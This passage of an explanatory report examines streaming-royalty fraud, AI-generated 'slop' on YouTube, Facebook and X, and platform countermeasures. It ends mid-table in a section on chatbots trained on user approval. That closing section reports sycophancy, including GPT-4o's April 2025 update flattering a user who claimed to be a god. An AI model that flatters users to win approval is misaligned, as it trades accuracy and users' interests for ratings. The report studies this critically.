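On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64 and spend two years under supervision after his release.

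The indictment had put the fraudulent royalties at more than $10 million. Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimated Smith's total earnings at over $14 million but counted just over $8 million as fraudulent, which may explain why the final figure was lower. Smith's own figure of $12 million may also have included some royalties that the final figure left out.

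Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months in prison and the probation office had suggested 24, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. Smith's lawyers wanted probation, arguing that the harm to any one artist was negligible. If a million artists shared an $8 million loss equally, each would lose only $8 over seven years, but the total taken would still be $8 million. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that each fake play "diluted the value of every legitimate stream" in the same accounting period. Fake page reads have the same effect on Kindle Unlimited.

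It is harder to judge whether the sentence will deter anyone. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the alliance saw a "perceived lack of a legal risk" as part of the problem. Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the United States, though a Danish court had already sentenced someone for it. MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* quotes Smith telling the judge that he had created a "perverse business model". The margin on each account made that model very profitable.

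### Minimum plays and weighted plays

Since early 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. When it announced the rule, it said that tens of millions of tracks had between 1 and 1,000 plays and earned an average of three cents a month. Distributors often have a minimum for withdrawals, so much of that money never reached musicians. Spotify keeps none of the money it withholds, which stays in the royalty pool and goes to tracks that meet the threshold.

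The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* notes that the company presented the rule as a way to curb manipulation and that the rule was criticised. Small artists objected that real people had played their songs and that the money would now go to more successful musicians. The figure of three cents a month is for one track, so the losses add up across a catalogue. At 0.3 cents a play, a musician with 30 songs that each get 900 plays a year would lose $81, while someone with the same 27,000 plays on a single song would receive the full amount. The rule is therefore hardest on people with a large catalogue and a small, loyal audience. For them, $81 might cover a distributor's annual fee.

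The minimum makes it less profitable to spread fake plays thinly. Suppose Smith had divided his 4 billion plays evenly among 400,000 songs (prosecutors say only "hundreds of thousands"), over five years and four services. Each song would have had 500 plays a year on each service, too few for Spotify to pay anything under the 2024 rule. A fraudster could concentrate the plays on fewer songs, but that would make each song more conspicuous.

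Spotify offers a statistic in support of the rule. Daily Sabah's *Spotify blocks over 50M AI-generated, spam tracks from recommendations* reports the company's claim that tracks very likely to be AI-generated are ten times more likely than others to miss the minimum. This cannot be a simple comparison of percentages across the catalogue. If it were, at most 10% of the other tracks could miss the minimum, even if every AI track did. Yet tens of millions of tracks missed it in 2023, out of a catalogue of not much over 100 million. Spotify may be comparing odds, or only recent uploads. In any case, the figure shows that few people play most AI tracks, which would be true with or without a minimum.

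Deezer, a French service, chose to weight plays instead of cutting them off. It introduced what it calls artist-centric payment in France in late 2023, together with Universal Music Group, the largest record company. A play counts double if the artist has at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. It counts double again if the listener sought the song out instead of receiving it from an algorithm. The formula becomes

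payment = *R* × (the artist's weighted plays) / (all weighted plays),

so a song that someone deliberately chooses by an established artist can earn four times as much as a hobbyist's song that comes up automatically. Deezer also stopped paying for noise from the pool.

The second doubling is meant to make plays a better proxy for satisfaction, since searching for a song is stronger evidence of wanting it than failing to skip it. The first doubling's requirement of 500 listeners makes it harder to qualify using a handful of accounts, but it mostly reflects the size of a musician's audience. Universal, which helped design the scheme, represents few musicians with audiences below that threshold. A musician with 400 devoted fans gets half the weight of one with 600 casual listeners.

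### AI-generated music

Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, when it began publishing counts. The number rose to 20,000 by April and over 30,000 by September, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Deezer judged that up to 70% of the plays of these tracks were fraudulent and excluded those plays from royalties.

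The 70% applies only to plays of AI-generated music, which Deezer estimated in mid-2025 at about 0.5% of all plays on the service, so the fraudulent part was at most 0.35% of the total. The figure also depends on Deezer's own software to detect both the AI music and the fraud. Even with a generous allowance for error, most people uploading AI music in bulk do not seem to be finding an audience, and many appear to be faking plays.

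#### Did Spotify delete 50 million tracks?

On 20 October 2026 Spotify announced that during the year it had stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks that it considered spam or AI slop, the common name for low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk. Press reports confused this with deleting the tracks. Hürriyet Daily News' *Spotify cracks down on AI-generated ‘slop’* first states that Spotify had removed them from the service, then explains further down that it had removed them from recommendations. The second version is correct, and Mediasat's *Spotify pulls over 50 million AI slop tracks from recommendations* (2026) states that the tracks are still on the platform. Spotify may have deleted some of them for other reasons, but it has not claimed to have deleted all 50 million.

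The company did delete more than 75 million other tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules. Spotify had already given that figure in September 2025, for the previous 12 months, and declined to update it a year later, as Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) points out. The tracks were not necessarily all made with AI. Spotify called them "spammy", which can also describe duplicates and very short tracks by humans, but Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, and several other reports applied the AI label to all of them.

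Spotify compiled its list from what listeners skipped, ignored or reported as unwanted, along with upload patterns, track metadata and outside AI-detection tools. It says complaints about such tracks have since fallen markedly, but gives no numbers.

Fewer complaints would benefit listeners. The change does much less about fraud, because bots can play songs without recommendations. Smith's programs played the songs he chose, and would have kept playing them even if Spotify had hidden those songs from everyone else. Only the deletions and the payment rules affect income from bot plays.

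#### Labels, bans and unpaid tracks

Since September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles with no real person behind them. By default, it keeps their music out of recommendations unless the listener follows the artist. The company told Fortune (2026) that musicians' use of AI varies widely, but that it can clearly determine whether a profile represents a real person. It has not stopped paying for music just because it is made with AI. Earlier in 2026, a spokesperson said the priority was stopping spam and impersonation, not filtering music by how it was made.

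Other services have been stricter. By August 2026 Tidal had stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks, and it later decided to remove them. Bandcamp largely forbids AI-generated music. Deezer promised to let listeners filter it out by the end of the year. YouTube then announced that it would stop paying a share of subscription revenue for fully AI-generated music. Engadget's *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* notes that uploaders may still be able to earn advertising money and that YouTube has announced no plan to remove the tracks. None of these late-2026 measures has been in force long enough to show an effect on fraud or on musicians' incomes.

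Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, an opinion piece from August 2026, offers an explanation for the difference in approach. On a subscription service, every AI track draws on the pool that pays the artists the service needs to keep, whereas on an advertising service, another video is another place to put an advert. YouTube's later decision fits this fairly well, since it cut off the subscription money and may have left the advertising money alone. The argument has limits, because fake use does not directly raise what Spotify pays out, as with Amazon's fund. Spotify's motive to act therefore depends on pressure from artists, record companies and annoyed listeners.

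A ban on AI music would also exclude some people who are not cheating. Breaking Rust, an act widely believed to be AI-generated, has around 700,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. If those listeners are real, their plays are not fraudulent, just as it is not fraud to finish an AI-written romance on Kindle Unlimited. Nor would a ban stop people from using bots to play music made by humans, as Smith did at first.

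### Paying by each listener's own plays

An older proposal would change the division itself. Instead of pooling everyone's money, the service would divide each subscriber's fee among the artists that the subscriber played. If *fᵢ* is the part of listener *i*'s fee that goes to royalties, *nᵢ* the number of times that listener played the artist and *Nᵢ* all of that listener's plays, then

payment = Σᵢ *fᵢ* × *nᵢ* / *Nᵢ*.

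Under user-centric payment, Maria's $7 would go to the jazz trio and Tom's $7 to the pop star, although Tom played nine times as much music. Supporters consider this fairer because nobody's money goes to artists they have never played. A defender of the present system could reply that the star would earn no more than the trio for nine times as much listening.

The change would also make Smith's scheme unprofitable. A bot account that put $7 into the royalties could never take out more than $7, however many songs it played, and since the subscription cost $9.99, it would lose about $3 a month. Accounts stolen from real subscribers would still be worth something to a fraudster, because somebody else pays the fee. The fraudster might even need fewer fake plays, since a single play would capture the whole $7 if the account's owner had played nothing that month.

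Estimates of who would gain if each listener's fee followed that listener's plays come mostly from recalculating past payments. Jari Muikku's *Pro Rata and User Centric Distribution Models* (2017) did this with Spotify data from Finland. The top 0.4% of artists received 9.9% of the money under the existing system and would have received 5.6% under the alternative. A larger French study, which the Centre national de la musique published in 2021, used 2019 data from Deezer and Spotify. The ten most-played artists would have lost about 17% of their royalties. Classical music would have gained 24%, while rap would have lost 21%, presumably because rap fans play so much music that each play would earn a smaller share of their fee.

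Both studies suggest that the present formula favours the biggest artists, but changing it would do little for the smallest, because they have so few plays. In the French data, artists ranked below 10,000th would have received about 5% more on average, which was at most a few euros a year for most of them.

These recalculations also assume that people's behaviour would stay the same. Under user-centric payment, an artist would gain most from fans who play little else, and would have reason to ask them to listen to nobody else for the rest of the month. SoundCloud has paid about 100,000 independent artists this way since 2021, but its users and music differ a good deal from Spotify's. No service of Spotify's size has tried user-centric payment across its whole catalogue.

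## Payment for views and mass-produced AI content

Michael Smith used bots to play his AI-generated songs, so it did not matter whether anyone liked them. On social media, AI-generated pictures and videos often attract real people, sometimes in very large numbers. Facebook, YouTube and X all pay creators according to some measure of how many people see or respond to their posts.

### How reach becomes money

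In 2024, Facebook's Performance bonus paid selected creators according to how well their public posts did. It covered photographs as well as videos, so a single popular picture could earn money. Since 2023, X has paid people for the responses their posts draw from its paying subscribers.

YouTube pays creators in two ways. For a long video, the creator gets a share of the money from the adverts shown with it. This would not work for Shorts, the brief vertical videos that people swipe through in a feed, because the adverts appear between one creator's video and the next. As Search Engine Journal explains, YouTube pools the revenue from Shorts and divides it among creators by views, much as Spotify divides royalties by plays. Each country has its own pool, and creators keep 45% of their allocation.

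If the pool is $1 million, paid creators' Shorts have 10 billion views, and creators keep 45% of the money, the rate is 4.5 cents per thousand views. A Short with a million views earns $45, and one with 20,000 views earns 90 cents.

YouTube's pool, however, comes from advertising rather than subscriptions. If AI-generated Shorts get people to watch longer and see more adverts, the pool can grow along with the number of views, and other creators may lose nothing. They lose money if the AI videos take views that would have gone to them, or if advertisers spend the same amount however many Shorts people watch.

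### When a video costs almost nothing to make

Someone who spends $60 of labour on a Short that earns 90 cents loses $59.10. If software can make the same Short for 10 cents, the profit is 80 cents, and a thousand such Shorts make a profit of $800 without being any better or more popular. Generative AI made it worthwhile to produce things that very few people would previously have bothered to make.

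Long videos can be far more profitable. Search Engine Journal cites a Fortune profile of Adavia Davis, who runs a network of AI-generated channels. His most lucrative channel publishes six-hour history documentaries narrated by an artificial voice that imitates David Attenborough. Each costs about $60 to make, because AI does nearly all the work. Fortune reviewed payment records showing that the network brought in roughly $40,000 to $60,000 a month, of which 85% to 89% was profit. Videos this long also suit any ranking that gives weight to watch time, particularly if they keep playing after the viewer falls asleep.

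Nobody can predict which post will spread, but this also matters less when posts are cheap to produce. If each post independently has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, a person who publishes 10 has about a 10% chance of getting at least one hit, and a person who publishes 300 has about a 95% chance. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told MPR News (2025) that the aim of AI spam was "to basically win the algorithmic lottery".

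Payouts can be large relative to local wages. Michigan Public (2025) describes a student, Garilao, whose AI videos had earned him more than a year's salary in the entry-level job he expected to get after graduating. He said his income was especially high in May because he had added characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular series of absurd AI-generated memes.

### The strange images on Facebook

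By 2024, Facebook users were seeing AI-generated pictures of starving children, disasters and animal-shaped houses. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for such images. These creators were learning to make the images from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram, a messaging app.

One of these influencers, Gyan Abhishek, gave a lesson in Hindi in which he showed viewers a page called "Anita Kumari". It had 112,000 followers and posted almost only AI-generated images of emaciated people, starving children and natural disasters. One showed a skeletal old man being eaten by insects. Abhishek said that Indians were emotional and would like, comment on and share such a picture, and he advised viewers to set up their own pages and collect the Performance bonus.

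He then turned to "Dream Home", a page with 113,000 followers that showed houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and hummingbirds. Most of its visitors came from abroad, mainly the United States. Abhishek noted that American traffic was worth more, so a page could earn well from fewer views. He pointed to a mushroom-shaped house and said that the more unusual the picture, the more engagement it would get.

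Abhishek claimed that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes. The picture of the old man had received 700 likes in two to four hours, and he said its owner must have earned $100 from it, though at the rate he gave it would have been $70. His figures are poor evidence of what people typically earned, because he was estimating someone else's income and, as he teaches others to make money this way, he had a reason to make it sound easy.

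The guides help explain how a successful idea spread. A page owner who discovers that mushroom houses do well would probably prefer to keep it secret, but a teacher who earns money from tutorials or from selling guides can profit from publishing the discovery, even if the students never earn anything.

#### Finding what works by trial and error

A page owner can find a popular subject without understanding the audience. Suppose she generates and posts 30 pictures on Monday, including religious scenes, sick children and odd buildings. By Tuesday morning, a picture of a house shaped like a mushroom has 5,000 likes, and the other 29 have fewer than 100 each. She asks the image generator for 30 more houses shaped like plants and animals, posts them, and bases Wednesday's batch on the most popular one.

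This is a simple form of selection. She produces variations, copies the one with the most likes and starts again. After a few weeks the page may be full of images that nobody would have thought of at the start. Facebook's ranking contributes to the selection by showing each picture to some users and spreading the ones that get a response. Facebook's score, which was built around comments and shares, suited such pictures well because even a short prayer under a picture of a sick child counted as an interaction.

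Some of the mushroom house's 5,000 likes were probably due to luck, so its imitations will do worse on average than the original. That would discourage an illustrator who had to spend a day on each one, but a batch with 29 failures is still worthwhile for someone who needs only a few seconds per image.

The troll farms that Jeff Allen studied in 2019 reduced the risk of a post failing by copying posts that had already succeeded. With an image generator, people can copy just the idea, which is harder for Facebook to detect than a duplicate picture. Search Engine Journal reported that Meta announced a crackdown on unoriginal content in July 2025, days after YouTube changed its own rules. A newly generated picture, such as one of a house that looks like a giraffe, may not break a rule against reposting other people's work.

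It is not obvious that engagement metrics should treat AI-generated images differently from real ones. Many people presumably enjoy looking at an imaginary house, much as they might enjoy a cartoon. The picture of the dying man is a clearer case of gaming, because it gets its likes from pity for someone who does not exist, but a like count does not distinguish between the two.

### How much of the feed is AI-generated?

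The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, staff went through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country and picked out those they considered AI slop, which they defined as careless, low-quality content generated automatically to gain views and subscribers or to influence political opinion. The data are from October 2025.

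Search Engine Journal reported that 278 of 15,000 channels published nothing but AI slop. Together, these had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and estimated advertising revenue of $117 million a year. The most viewed, India's Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views at the time of the study. Most of its more than 500 videos showed a realistic monkey in comic or touching human situations, and many reused almost the same plot. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, in which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views with only 140 videos.

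The 278 channels had collected 63 billion views over their whole existence. YouTube said in 2025 that Shorts were getting more than 200 billion views a day, so that is about as many as all Shorts receive in eight hours. The study left out channels that mix AI slop with other material and channels too small to be among a country's top 100, so the total number of views for AI slop must be higher.

#### The revenue estimates

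Kapwing took its earnings figures from Social Blade, a website that estimates income from public view counts, and used the midpoint of each estimated range. It did not see any channel's accounts. For Bandar Apna Dost, this method gave $4.25 million a year, or about $2.05 per thousand views. Kapwing notes that channels like this may be earning millions only if they are taking payment for their views.

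Davis's payment records suggest that this rate is too high. His network earned $40,000 to $60,000 a month from about 60 million views (2 million a day), or 67 cents to $1 per thousand views. At that rate, Bandar Apna Dost's views would be worth $1.4 million to $2.1 million. If they were all views of Shorts, at the 4.5 cents per thousand in the earlier example, they would be worth only about $93,000. That Shorts rate is in the range that creators have commonly reported.

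The $117 million estimate could therefore be several times too high, and the error could be much larger if most of the views came from Shorts. Even $93,000 would be a very good income for a small team with low costs, so people have an incentive to make such videos whether or not the larger estimate is right.

#### Two tests with new accounts

Kapwing also created a YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that appeared. None of the first 16 was AI slop or brainrot, Kapwing's term for compulsive, nonsensical videos. Of the 500, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were brainrot. The two categories can overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

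In May 2026 Kapwing did the same on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. It also examined 10,742 videos on the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the children's videos but only 1.3% of fashion videos and 1.6% of fitness videos. Humans had made only three of 100 videos tagged #cartoonkids. One video for pre-school children used Sesame Street characters to count cookies, but the numbers did not match the cookies. Its comments were full of meaningless strings of letters, which Kapwing says boost a video's visibility.

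The differences between categories make economic sense. A cartoon or a narrated science lesson can be made without a real person on camera, but viewers of fitness and fashion videos usually want to see what a real body can do or how real clothes fit. Small children are also less likely than adults to notice mistakes, as in the Elsagate affair.

Each feed test used a single account. Both platforms adjust what they show to the user's behaviour, so the 500 videos in one feed are not independent observations. If the tester paused on a few AI-generated videos to decide how to classify them, the pauses could have led the platform to show more of them. The tests also describe a new user's feed, which may be very different from that of someone who has used the app for years.

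The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that judging slop by eye is subjective. The TikTok study's definition was also broad. "Obvious use of AI-generated visuals" was enough for a video to count, so a careful educational cartoon made with AI would have counted as slop along with the miscounted cookies. The 59% is probably better read as a rough measure of visible AI use in one feed than as a measure of bad videos.

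Kapwing admits that only Google knows whether YouTube's recommender favours these videos or people upload a great many of them. If 21% of uploads were AI-generated, a ranking that treated them like any other video would also show 21%. If only 5% of uploads were AI-generated, showing 21% would suggest that the ranking was promoting them. Search Engine Journal argues that Shorts suit AI spam because they play without a click, so a striking image in the first two or three seconds is enough to stop someone from swiping. On a long video, the creator must first persuade the viewer to click and then keep them watching for minutes. This is plausible, though Davis's six-hour documentaries are an exception.

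### Invented news

False news stories can attract viewers as well as videos of talking monkeys can, and they do more damage. During the trial of the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs, 26 channels published about 900 fake AI-generated videos about the case, which received nearly 70 million views, according to an analysis cited by Search Engine Journal. Another channel, True Crime Case Files, presented more than 150 AI-generated murder stories as real. One of them, about an invented crime in Colorado, had almost 2 million views before 404 Media exposed it.

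DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used artificial newsreaders, made-up headlines and scripts written by language models to exploit interest in Russia's war against Ukraine. On 2 January 2026, for example, a channel called Expert News announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

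A channel that invents an event can publish at once, while a traditional news organisation needs time to establish what has happened. The channel can also try several versions to see which gets the most views. The same method produces mushroom houses, and the network may have had no political aim, although it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the motive is money or propaganda.

### YouTube's rules

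YouTube has two main ways to act against mass-produced videos. It can exclude a channel from the YouTube Partner Program, its revenue-sharing scheme, which stops the payments but leaves the videos online. It can also remove videos or close a channel for breaking its rules against spam and deceptive practices. Press reports often confuse the two.

#### The change of name in July 2025

YouTube had long refused to pay for what it called repetitious content. On 15 July 2025 it renamed this "inauthentic content" and specified that the rule covered mass-produced material. Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* reported that many creators were worried, while advertisers welcomed the news. A YouTube spokeswoman called the change a "minor update". The company also reassured people who make reaction videos and commentary that it had not changed the separate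 rule on reusing others' material.

In June 2026, YouTube's guidelines still defined inauthentic content as material that looked as if it came from a template with little variation, or that was easy to reproduce at scale. The rule never banned AI, and a channel complied if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed.

That test would have been fairly easy to pass with AI. A language model can write a hundred scripts with different plots, so it became easy to vary content at about the same time as it became easy to produce it. The Mykolaiv story and a report of another imaginary attack would differ from each other even though both were false.

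#### Removals and surveys in 2026

In his annual letter of January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on the company's systems against spam and clickbait. Several of the largest slop channels disappeared that month, including Cuentos Facinantes, the most-subscribed slop channel in the world, which showed poor imitations of the cartoon *Dragon Ball*. Net Influencer reports that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed channels on Kapwing's list were gone or empty, with 11 no longer existing and five left without videos. The 16 channels had a combined 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. Tubefilter (2026) put the number of channels affected at 18 or more.

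If Kapwing's totals are right, those 16 channels had about 7% of the 63 billion views. The other 84 on the list stayed up, at least for the time being. YouTube has also tended to act after press attention. In 2025, it stopped paying two makers of fake film trailers after an investigation by the entertainment news site Deadline, and that August it removed three channels after questions from the Guardian. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 YouTube removed several channels with AI-generated videos about the supposed collapse of Democratic-run states only after the news site Semafor had written about them.

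By June 2026 YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seemed like AI slop. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports concerns that the answers may be inaccurate and that Google might use them to train its own video generators.

Such a survey is at least an attempt to measure something other than viewing time. But it combines whether software made the video with whether the video is any good, and these questions can have different answers. A viewer who dislikes a human-made slideshow with a flat voice may call it slop, while a convincing AI-generated fake report from a war zone may score very well.

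#### Three categories in July 2026

In July 2026 YouTube replaced the label "inauthentic content" with three named categories. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) sets them out:

- *Generic or repetitive content* looks as if it came from a template, or feels repetitive after several videos from the same channel. An example is a series that puts its characters in the same situation again and again with the same outcome.
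- *Unsatisfying or off-putting content* depends on emotionally manipulative formulas, or shocks people only to get views. YouTube's examples include repeated scenes of animals in distress and realistic images of a celebrity's invented death.
- *AI personas related to sensitive topics* are artificial experts who advise people on health, law, money or politics, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies.

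These rules decide whether a channel gets paid. Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* says that YouTube will remove such videos, but Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* says that they may stay online if they follow the general rules. YouTube's own guidelines support Search Engine Journal's version. A channel can lose its income for off-putting videos whether or not it used AI to make them.

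The changes to YouTube's section on inauthentic content between June and late August are hard to reconcile with the claim by Matt Halprin, its vice president of trust and safety, that there was "no change in our underlying policy at all". The June version did not mention artificial doctors or animals in peril, and mainly required videos to differ from one another. By late August YouTube also required each video to deliver "creative, educational, or other value", and had removed the assurance about what the average viewer could tell. A channel with an AI lawyer who covered a new subject each week would have met the June requirements but not the August ones. YouTube may already have been refusing to pay such channels under its broader requirement for original and authentic work, but their owners could not have learned that from the section.

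The new wording is closer to what YouTube presumably wants, videos that people are glad to have watched, but it is much harder to apply consistently. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether 50 videos share a plot, but they may well disagree about whether a video has educational value or relies too heavily on emotion. Many successful human-made videos about rescued dogs could be judged either way.

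Reviewers cannot watch every video. YouTube says they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the videos that make up the largest share of its watch time. This is a sensible way to find out what earns a channel money, but an operator who knows this could put care into only the most popular videos.

#### Letting channels correct themselves

Closing a channel is a severe penalty if the decision is wrong. In autumn 2026 YouTube confirmed that it was testing an alternative for some creators who faced immediate closure under its spam rules. *YouTube schimbă strategia împotriva canalelor care inundă platforma*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galati, quotes the company as saying that eligible channels would be able to edit or remove the offending videos themselves. Some channels that would normally have been closed had stayed up without any videos.

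The newspaper suggests that the test could separate careless creators from industrial operations. A person who had relied too much on AI would notice the warning and adjust, while an automated channel would keep uploading the same material and give YouTube another reason to close it. This would work against operators who miss the warning, but one who reads it can delete the videos, follow the rules for a while and start again, or move to another channel, since replacing the lost videos costs very little.

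### Human creators caught by the rules

"Faceless" creators, who make videos without appearing on camera, are among those who complain most about YouTube's campaign. They may record a voice over drawings, for example, or film landscapes to accompany quiet music. Constantin reports that they claim the recommender has begun to favour presenters who show their faces, and that this penalises work made entirely by humans.

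Although AI spam often consists of stock images with a voice over them, a visible face is a poor proxy for human authorship. Many people stay off camera because they are shy or want privacy, and an AI-generated presenter can have a very convincing face. If YouTube does rank videos with faces higher, spammers will add faces. The creators' evidence for this is mostly their own falling view counts, which competition or a change in taste might also have caused. Only YouTube could show how much weight its ranking gives to a face.

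By December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, some creators were complaining that YouTube's AI-driven moderation had closed their channels and then rejected their appeals with standard replies. Their situation resembles that of the authors whose accounts Amazon closed without a clear explanation.

Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes an automated enforcement system from a paper by Google researchers. The system assesses groups of accounts instead of single videos. One part detects scripts that follow the same template and channels that publish faster than a person could. Another groups accounts that appear to share the same source. If enough accounts in a group use the same pattern, the system closes the whole group. Over six months it closed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels, and the researchers reported that fewer than 1%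 of the decisions were overturned. Despite the article's title, Google has not confirmed that YouTube uses this system.

Judging accounts as a group makes sense when videos are cheap to make, because a spammer can replace one video far more easily than a whole network of accounts. But Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter about the creator business, points out that legitimate companies also share templates, schedules and equipment. His examples are podcast networks, children's media companies and firms that translate one programme for several channels.

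He also warns against taking the 1% as an error rate. The figure includes only groups that appealed and won, which is 500 of the 50,000, or about 1,300 channels if those groups were of average size. If 2,000 of the closed groups were legitimate, a quarter of them appealed, and 80% of those appeals succeeded, YouTube would overturn 400 decisions, or 0.8% of the total, although 4% had been wrong. The figure could also include closures that were correct, since a persistent spammer can sometimes win an appeal.

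YouTube's own incentives are mixed. It earns advertising revenue from slop that people watch, but advertisers do not want their brands next to it. The company has also been giving creators its own AI tools, and in September 2025 it announced that people would be able to generate clips with Google's Veo 3 Fast model in the Shorts camera. Halprin says YouTube is "agnostic" about the tools people use. That is reasonable, since a careless video is no better for being human-made, but it leaves the company with the more difficult job of judging quality.

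Koebler complains more broadly that AI slop harms artists and photographers by diverting attention from them, whether or not its makers are paid. Refusing to pay for a video removes one reason to make it, but if the recommender keeps showing the video, it still takes a place in the feed that another creator could have had.

### Paid posting on X

X, formerly Twitter, began sharing advertising revenue with popular posters in July 2023. At first it paid only for adverts shown to paying subscribers among the replies to a post, and posters had to be subscribers too. A post that started a long argument created more room for adverts than one that people agreed with but did not reply to, so the payment rule favoured provocation more directly than Facebook's interaction score had.

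In November 2024 X stopped basing payments on those adverts and began to pay according to engagement from subscribers. Payments no longer depended directly on the length of the argument below a post. But replies are a form of engagement, so posters still had a reason to annoy subscribers into answering.

People call the resulting behaviour reply farming. One kind is posting a question or an insult that people find hard to ignore, such as a claim that nobody over 30 should wear trainers. The other is posting large numbers of replies beneath famous accounts' posts, where many people will see them. Language models made the second kind very easy, because a program can write a bland but relevant reply to every new post within seconds.

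In November 2025 X added a label to profiles showing the country where an account was based. Users soon found a number of accounts that presented themselves as American and posted about American politics but appeared to be run from other continents. This was consistent with the suspicion that some of them were posting for money, since American politics reliably provokes arguments and a payment that is modest in New York can be a good wage in Dhaka. Abhishek had similarly advised his students about American audiences on Facebook.

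But an account's location does not show why someone runs it. An account in eastern Europe may belong to a business, a government or an American who has moved there. The labels could also be wrong, for instance when someone used software to disguise their location.

Several cryptocurrency businesses also ran apps that gave people points or tokens for posting on X about particular projects, a practice known as "InfoFi" (information finance). These apps scored posts by their own formulas, so a change in X's payments would not have removed the incentive. In January 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company would no longer allow apps that reward people for posting, and X withdrew their access to its data. He blamed them for a large amount of AI slop and reply spam.

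Kaito, one of the best-known of these businesses, then closed its reward scheme, and the price of its token fell. The fall suggests investors expected the ban to reduce paid posting, but it does not measure how many spam replies disappeared. A fair test would count the automated replies under posts from a fixed set of popular accounts in the weeks before and after the ban. It would also need to check whether the same operators had switched to collecting X's own payments. This would be expensive for outsiders, because X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

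## Chatbots trained and ranked on users' approval

The language models that write bland replies beneath famous accounts on X are themselves trained partly on an engagement metric. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, record how people react to a chatbot's answers and use those reactions to train later versions. On a separate website, people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and companies compete for a high place in the ranking based on those votes.

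Training a chatbot on users' approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Sometimes the site shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. OpenAI can also see whether users come back the next day.

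Ratings of single answers can go straight into reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes an answer, software gives it a numerical reward, and an adjustment makes highly rewarded answers more likely in future. Comparisons need another step. Engineers usually train a second model to give every answer a score, *r*, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

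If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is 73%. Once this second model predicts people's choices well, its scores can serve as rewards for answers that nobody has seen.

Return visits are harder to use in this way, because it is rarely clear which answer brought a person back. But a company can still use them to choose which version of a chatbot to release. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares how many people return to each.

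Users' approval is a proxy for whether a chatbot helped them. Someone who asks whether a contract is safe to sign often cannot tell whether the answer is right, so a confident wrong answer may get a thumbs-up. The company records that vote before any trouble with the contract appears. Satisfaction surveys like YouTube's would not fully solve this, because a satisfied chatbot user may simply have heard what they hoped to hear.

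### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Users soon complained of extravagant flattery. In one exchange reported by Fortune, a person claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave more detail on 2 May 2025.

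OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

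Invented scores for two answers to someone who has asked for an opinion of a weak business plan show how this could happen:

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
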